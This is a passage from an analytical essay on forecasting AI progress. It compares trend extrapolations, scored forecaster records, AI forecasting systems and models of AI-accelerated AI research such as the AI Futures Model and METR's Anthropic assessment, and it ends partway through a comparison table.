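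The corrections moved the date by 27 months. In the February 2026 example, switching between four-month and seven-month doublings moves the one-year date by almost as much. Anyone can see the effect of a doubling time, but finding the bug required reading the code. Time-horizon extension was presented as the simple method, yet it included a threshold, a curve with a hidden limit and a feedback from AI research.

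### Whether the tasks resemble real work

A forecaster could make all these choices carefully and still extend the wrong series. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work because each has an answer that a computer can check. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs on their internal work.

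METR's own measurements stop at 16 hours, so Naam uses estimates that convert a model's ECI score into a time horizon. He calculates that the estimated 80% horizon for the same model is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. His largest ratios use an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

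If the gap stays the same size, it delays a forecast without changing the trend. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress, and a factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or 28 months. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. That would be more serious, because the slope would be wrong as well as the level. But four months is a short time to measure a slope, as the estimates for 2024 and 2025 showed.

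A one-month task is 9.7 doublings away from a starting point of 12 minutes in September 2026. The trend would reach it around the end of 2029 with four-month doublings and in spring 2032 with seven-month doublings. If the starting point is 26.7 hours instead, the same two doubling times give July 2027 and March 2028.

Naam responds to the objections that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The first objection has some merit, because converting an index into hours adds another fitted curve, and the converted values lie beyond the range in which METR trusts its measurements. The second is hard to judge because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he criticizes for not publishing figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

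Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap. Suppose 15 percent of the jobs people give an AI cannot be done by anyone, whatever their length. To succeed on 80 percent of all jobs, the AI must succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones. For a model with GPT-5's original success curve, this cuts the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, while the 50% horizon only falls from 137 minutes to about 88. If 20 percent of the jobs are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. These percentages are invented, but the example shows that an 80% horizon measured on real work depends heavily on which jobs people give the AI. A comparison of 50% horizons would depend much less on that choice.

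Other evidence supports Naam's broader point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR also acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

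But METR also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though the horizons were at very different levels. If that holds for work inside AI companies, a forecaster can keep the trend's slope and set a higher threshold to make up for the difference in level. Lifland's ten-year threshold did this in 2025. It is 120 times as long as a one-month threshold, a factor about as large as most of Naam's bigger ratios. Naam's figures are therefore a weaker objection to Lifland's forecast than to forecasts that treat a one-month horizon on METR's tasks as the ability to do a month of a researcher's job.

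### What to state in advance

The three thresholds and three doubling times in the example give nine dates, and choosing between 50% and 80% success doubles that to eighteen. A forecaster who makes these choices after seeing the results can get almost any date from these data, so both someone who expects AGI soon and someone who doubts that it is coming can find a reasonable-looking line to support their view.

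A forecaster should therefore name the series, including the version of the task set and the success rate, and give the starting value with its confidence interval. They should also specify the curve and the fitting window, with results for at least one other window. If recent growth differs from the long-run rate, they should state how much weight each gets. They should justify the threshold separately and explain whether it allows for the difference between test tasks and real work. If the curve bends upward, they should include the date when it reaches infinity.

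A trend forecast also needs a prediction that people can check early and a plan for when the measurement fails. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, four-month doublings lead to 74 hours by the end of the year, and seven-month doublings lead to 34. These predictions are far enough apart to test, but both are above 16 hours, the point at which METR's tasks stopped being reliable. A forecaster could have known in May that the original tasks could not distinguish them. Naming a replacement then, such as a particular set of longer tasks or a fixed conversion from ECI, would have kept the forecast testable and prevented the forecaster from later picking whichever measure made the forecast look best.

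## What the scored record on AI progress shows

Since 2022, forecasters have published hundreds of predictions about AI, and enough can now be scored to compare the accuracy of people, trend lines and small statistical models. Most of the predictions were made one to three years ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

One of the largest scored comparisons comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the superforecasters' inputs for Bio Anchors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022 and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. They covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

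*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the results, compares the participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

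This result favors simple methods, but it is weak evidence about AI. The institute says the rules did well partly because some questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also pools all 38 questions, so a rule could do well overall while failing on AI. The no-change rule must have failed on the AI benchmarks, because scores rose a lot. A trend rule's accuracy on AI alone depends on which past scores it extends and what curve it uses.

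The participants themselves did badly on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
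| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is scored as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score is 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, so their better result on AI may not reflect better insight. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

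### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores on 38 language models and six benchmarks. The two simplest methods fit an S-shaped curve directly:

score = σ(a × x + b)

Here x is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The other four methods add a step. They first fit a straight line that predicts a model's general capability from x, then an S-curve that predicts its benchmark score from that capability:

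capability = c × x + d

score = σ(e × capability + f)

Pimpale and colleagues measured capability in two ways. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other, called PC-1, is the single number that best summarizes a model's scores across several benchmarks. When they tested PC-1, they left out the benchmark they were trying to predict.

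They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They scored only predictions for frontier models, those that no earlier or cheaper model had beaten. The root mean squared errors were as follows, where 0.1 means ten percentage points:

| Intermediate step | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
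|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Going through PC-1 cut the error of the release-date forecast by about a third. That looks like a win for complexity, since the two-step method has four parameters instead of two. But putting the first equation into the second gives:

score = σ(e × (c × x + d) + f) = σ(ec × x + (ed + f))

This is the one-step curve again, with a = ec and b = ed + f. The extra step changes which data determine the curve but leaves the forecast with the same range of possible shapes. The one-step method uses only the scores of the few frontier models on a single benchmark. The two-step method fits its S-curve to all the available models, including weaker ones, and PC-1 brings in results from other benchmarks. More data reduces the variance of the estimates, much as cross-learning did in the M4 competition.

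An extra step can also make forecasts less accurate. Forecasting from compute with Elo as an intermediate step produced the largest error in the table, about two thirds higher than using compute alone. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there were few frontier models to score and some test periods lasted only two months.

Release date was a better predictor than compute whenever the forecast used an intermediate step, even though it doesn't itself cause progress. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that it predicts well because it reflects both larger training runs and better algorithms. Moore's law predicted technology costs almost as well as Wright's law for a similar reason.

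A second backtest, by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, compared simpler and more detailed formulas over a wider range of compute. It took a family of eight small open models and tested how well each formula predicted how often the model trained with the most compute would solve math problems. One formula used only training compute and had three parameters. Another had five because it treated model size and the amount of training text separately. The five-parameter formula fitted the whole set of results more closely but was not significantly better at predicting the highest-compute model's results from those of models trained with less compute.

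Both formulas were reliable only when they used models within roughly a hundredfold of the target's compute. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three and a half years. The limit may differ for larger models and other tasks, but a forecast of AGI in 2040 would have to reach much further ahead than three and a half years.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

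Pimpale and colleagues also made real forecasts, for January 2026. They used release date and Elo, because companies no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. Around the same time, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about where the same benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Actual |
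|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 2%, then 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while people were still answering.

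The formula's predictions for SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench were nearly the same as the crowd's. Both were too high on SWE-Bench Verified, the formula by 6 points and the crowd by 7, and much too low on Cybench, the formula by 16 points and the crowd by 20. The formula was slightly closer each time, but two benchmarks are too few to justify preferring it.

The crowd was far closer on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts. The formula's best guess for when AI would reach 1 was December 2026, a year too late. Its 95 percent interval included the actual date, but the interval was so wide (August 2025 to May 2033) that this is weak evidence of accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the formula, because its forecast relied on results from AI agents that nobody had put much effort into optimizing.

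The survey also shows that the no-change rule predicts AI benchmark scores poorly, although the rule had been hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey medians had a root mean squared error of about 12 points. Repeating the latest scores, including o3's, would have given an error of 35 points.

Epoch AI read the explanations some respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, and some didn't extrapolate the existing trend. But extrapolating would not have been enough, since the formula did that and its forecast was also much too low.

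The crowd did worse on AI's effects outside benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for about half of the miss and unexpectedly fast growth for the rest. A trend line fitted to the same outdated figure would also have started too low.

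Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score on these three questions is 0.26, about what someone would get by always answering 50 percent. Respondents also overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6 percent did.

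Benchmarks have clear rules and published scores, so forecasters can extrapolate from past results. Forecasts of when AI will replace software engineers or transform the economy are more like those in the second half of the survey, where the crowd's record was mixed.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations. The institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. The panel's 2050 median for AGI can't be scored yet, but several of its shorter-term forecasts can.

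The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Todd, a member of the panel, reports in an October 2026 scorecard that AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026.

He blames part of his error on treating equal point gains on benchmarks as equally hard. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20. The S-curves in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest follow this pattern, because a low score roughly doubles with each fixed increase in capability. A forecaster who saw FrontierMath rise from 2 to 24 percent and expected another 22 points would have badly underestimated how much the models had improved.

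Coding forecasts failed in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts from late 2025 of scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 percent by the time the institute published the results, and Todd puts the best score for the end of 2025 at 53 percent. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five of them. The forecast was too low, but a few lucky solutions could have exaggerated the error.

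By spring 2026 the panel had seen several such misses. The best 80% time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the institute asked how long the best would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Starting from 1.5 hours on April 20, the older, slower trend, which doubles every seven months, leads to 3.4 hours by the end of December. The experts' median matched that, whatever their reasoning. Doubling every four months leads to 6.4 hours, close to the 6 hours Todd had predicted. The two forecasts differ in the same way as trend lines fitted to long and short stretches of METR's data.

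Todd also scored revenue forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies may turn out too high. He found that most leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026.

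Todd chose which forecasts to include and had already argued publicly for short timelines, so his list is not a random sample. LEAP's published questions are better evidence because the institute recorded the forecasts before the outcomes. Those forecasts mostly show the same error.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest misses were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The LEAP panel was more optimistic. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, surveyed in August and September 2025, gave a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81 percent, and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

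In September 2026, as Todd reports, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In October, OpenAI published solutions to more than a hundred open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses from mathematicians, including Tim Santens, who had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". In November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

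The researchers' median implied a wait of about 29 years, and the actual wait was less than two. The LEAP median gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but a forecast with a 2040 deadline gets the same score whether the event happens in 2026 or 2039. Shorter deadlines show the error more clearly. Todd had given a 7 percent chance by December 2027. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

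Mathematics is a rare case in which forecasters can compare a benchmark with the real achievement it was meant to approximate. Todd had expected a considerable gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. But AI reached 94 percent on FrontierMath and solved its first Millennium problem at about the same time. A forecaster who had set a cautious threshold for mathematics would have been too late even if they had forecast FrontierMath scores perfectly.

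The gap has lasted longer in other work. In Hong's test of real tasks, the best models of late 2026 still fell short of the standard for an employee. Mathematics may be unusual because a computer can check a proof, which makes it easier to train a model and confirm its results. We therefore can't infer from mathematics how large the gap will be for running an AI research project.

### Short horizons and shared errors

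These failures to foresee progress are closely connected. The same improvements in language models drove all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, so the result is much closer to one surprise than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. If the outcomes had been as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be the smallest of the individual probabilities, 8.6 percent for the experts and 2.3 percent for the superforecasters, which is still a poor result.

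Nearly all the later forecasts also cover a single period in which progress sped up, so a forecaster who habitually gives high numbers would have scored well between 2024 and 2026 even without a good method. Such a forecaster would have scored badly on the climate questions, where a technology fell short of expectations. Cotra's January 2026 time-horizon forecast was too low for the same reason as many of the panel's, so it adds little independent evidence.

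A good short-term record has not helped identify whose long-term views are right. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The AI Digest survey allows a more direct comparison because respondents also gave a date for high-level machine intelligence. Half expected it by 2030. Epoch AI found that respondents who gave later dates did slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

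The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that, on a naive reading, the group's roughly accurate benchmark forecasts would put the world on track for its median date of 2030. The same argument would support the later dates other respondents expected, since their forecasts were about as good. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

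People who build detailed timeline models did well in the survey. Of 413 respondents, Cotra came third, and three members of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st. Kokotajlo, who came 41st, answered before o3 raised the starting scores. These results suggest that they understand AI progress better than most respondents, but their models may have contributed little to their rankings. The questions covered one year of benchmark scores and revenue, which a forecaster can predict without estimating how much compute AGI would need.

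Elaborate timeline models themselves have rarely been scored against events. The main exception is the *AI 2027* scenario, and the AI Futures Project judged that progress had been slightly slower than the scenario predicted.

### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by AI systems with those of superforecasters. Some questions ask how a published data series, such as a share price or an economic statistic, will change. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model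 to produce a final answer.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for that comparison in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

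AI did less well in tests against people answering the same questions at the same time, at least until spring. Metaculus ran one such test from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of its research, reports that professional forecasters still beat individual bots as of May. It adds that most claims that AI had matched people came from questions whose answers already existed, and that nobody had reliably reproduced those results in large live tests. But by November, Alexander judged that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

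A very simple rule, copying the market price, has also held up on ForecastBench. For questions from prediction markets, the benchmark gives each AI system the current price, which already combines many people's opinions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 entrants in August and found that none had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came close, but 442 entrants did worse than they would have by copying it.

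There is no comparable price for the arrival of AGI. The closest substitute is a pooled forecast such as Metaculus's, and nobody knows how accurate those forecasts are over ten or twenty years. ForecastBench can rank a new system 50 days after it enters, so a high rank there is evidence of skill on questions that resolve quickly.

Alexander calls AI progress an anomaly because forecasting techniques that work in other fields have failed there, and the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. AI systems draw on the same news and published forecasts as people, which may be why they make the same mistake. An AI system's success at forecasting elections and share prices is little reason to trust its date for AGI. If anything, its record on AI is a reason to suspect that the date is too late.

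## Whether AI that speeds up AI research breaks the trend

Forecasts may have underestimated how fast AI would progress partly because AI now helps to build its successors. A trend fitted to years when people did nearly all the research will give dates that are too late if AI takes over more of the work. If a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace and AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the wait falls to about 14 months, or less if the speed-up keeps growing.

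A forecaster can refit the trend line to recent data, but the new line includes only the speed-up that has already happened. Elaborate models are meant to estimate how much more is coming, and one of them was first seriously tested in November 2026.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. Like Davidson's model, it calculates progress in a loop:

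1. Human programmers and AI agents write the code for experiments.
2. The company runs as many experiments as its computers allow, and research taste determines how much it learns from each.
3. What it learns makes its algorithms more efficient. Multiplying that efficiency by training compute gives effective compute.
4. More effective compute produces an AI that is better at coding and has better research taste.

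The AI Futures Project divides the resulting path into three stages, the first of which ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The original version of its model estimated when the AC would arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a guessed threshold, then adjusting the trend for factors that could change its pace. Shortages of chips, money or staff could slow it. Help from AI could speed it up, as could a tendency for each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last.

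The second stage runs from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In this stage the company has as much code as it can use but must still wait for computers to run experiments, so research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, matters more. The stage's length depends on how much the shortage of computing power slows research, how good the AI's taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. Another parameter is the value of a top researcher's taste as a multiple of a median researcher's, which Lifland and Kokotajlo both put at 4 and Halstead at 4.35 in August 2026.

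In the third stage AI does all the research, and the question is whether progress keeps accelerating without more computing power. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes more research effort than the last. But each doubling also produces an AI with better taste, which gets more out of every experiment. In simplified form:

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = growth in effort needed / growth in effort supplied

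Suppose each doubling needs 1.8 times as much effort as the one before. If the better AI supplies twice as much effort, each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If it supplies only 1.6 times as much, each doubling takes 12.5 percent longer, and progress slows until the company gets more computers.

Small differences in two poorly known numbers therefore determine whether progress explodes or fizzles out, and the group's simulations included both outcomes. With Lifland's parameters, the December model gave a 26 percent chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 percent chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mostly to allow for AI that improves chips and automates the wider economy. Kokotajlo didn't have much trust in the model's date for AC, and he trusted its forecast for this stage even less.

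### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's December model put full coding automation three to five years later than its April 2025 model had. The group attributed the shift more to changes in how it modeled automated research than to new evidence. In particular, it now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

The forecasts then moved earlier twice. These are the two authors' medians for AC, after their own adjustments to the model:

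| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon that AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

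A plain exponential shows roughly how much each change mattered. From the 1.5-hour horizon of spring 2026, reaching three working years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year takes 10.4 doublings, or about 42 months at the new rate. The lower threshold alone accounts for about 9 months of the 24-month difference. So a good part of the revision came from a judgment about how capable a model seemed, and the rest came from measurements.

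### Extrapolating the speed-up of programmers

In August the group started giving the most weight to coding uplift, partly because the value that corresponds to AC is less uncertain than it is for time horizon. The three-parameter version, which gave Kokotajlo's date of May 2028, uses this formula:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

The target matters little. The full model put uplift at AC at 32 in the median case, and using that instead of Kokotajlo's 20 adds less than four months to the 21-month wait. The starting value matters much more:

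| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

Researchers had evidence for all three starting values. In February, METR (2026) reported on experiments that timed open-source developers with and without AI. Developers using the AI tools of early 2025 took 19 percent longer to finish tasks. In a later round, returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers who expected AI to help a lot stayed out of the study or didn't submit certain tasks.

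People who estimate their own uplift give higher figures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, and the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4- and 2-fold, depending on the question. In response to one version of the question, they put the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. The past figures imply that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, uplift would reach 20 in August 2028. Their prediction implies a doubling every 20 months, which would delay an uplift of 20 until 2033. The value of someone's work is a different quantity from coding speed, but the respondents didn't expect the past growth rate to continue.

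In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

### METR's estimate

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

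METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. The main figure is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

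That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of hard questions.

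METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which matches the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, the same share gives only 1.3. The 80 percent is the weakest part of the calculation because METR's reasons for it are secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

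METR had seen the evidence, though, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. A speed-up well above zero looks likely, but its size is much less certain, so a forecast that depends on a speed-up of 1.7 rather than 1.3 is poorly supported.

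### A feedback loop or a single step

A trend can get steeper even if AI isn't speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on data not used to fit them and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. But it attributed the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks reasoning models could explain Anthropic's acceleration too. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. This would also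 explain why the speed-up looks smaller across all developers, since OpenAI's faster growth is already part of the earlier trend.

METR partly allows for this. It says other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and it credits AI mainly with the pace a year later. Both claims can be true if the gains from a new training method fade as researchers use up the easy improvements, so that something else has to keep progress fast. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That counts against what Todd suggested in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large training run might explain the jump in capability with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz concedes that it was reasonable to see a single jump at Mythos in the results from public models, until METR added results from unreleased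 ones.

After a single step, progress in 2027 should continue at about twice the old rate, whereas a feedback loop should make it faster still. Lifland and colleagues ran their model with AI-driven speed-ups of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The excess over 1 therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, and if it grew by the same factor in the next six, the speed-up would reach about 3.5 in May 2027. METR should be able to distinguish that from 2, even with its rough methods.

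Davidson's own model is built on AI speeding up AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) found strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. More capable AI had clearly added a lot of research labor, which had sped up progress without running into a shortage of computing power. This counts against economists who thought such a shortage would prevent almost any gain. But the shortage could still slow progress later, once labor has grown much further ahead of computing power. Even without a lasting feedback loop, he expected full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which would break the old trend.

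### How much research AI can do

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, because algorithms are only one source of progress. In the growth rates used to correct Bio Anchors, training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, for a combined 10.8-fold. Doubling that pace means growing 10.8², or about 117-fold, a year. If training compute still grows 3.6-fold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 32-fold, which is a little over three times its old rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra, using slightly different assumptions, puts the increase at 2.5 to 3 times.

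Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labor and experiment compute matter equally:

research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

Tripling the output with the same computers takes nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of twelve. The two figures are close, which is encouraging, but self-reports have been unreliable before, and the calculation depends on METR's doubling being correct.

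A tenfold gain doesn't mean AI can do the research by itself. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

An AI that writes code and runs experiments all day can greatly speed up people who have good ideas, even if it has few of its own. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes similarly uneven abilities. On programming tasks that are easy to check, AI's 50% time horizon seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, it was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. The horizon on the easily checked tasks was therefore about 40 to 60 times as long as on typical company work.

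In the AI Futures Model's terms, the speed-up is good evidence that AC is close but weaker evidence that SAR is, because SAR needs research taste. There is some evidence that AI already has good research taste. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on it, though again only on tasks with checkable answers.

### What the full model adds

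In November, Lifland and colleagues set their full model beside several simpler ways of dating SAR:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
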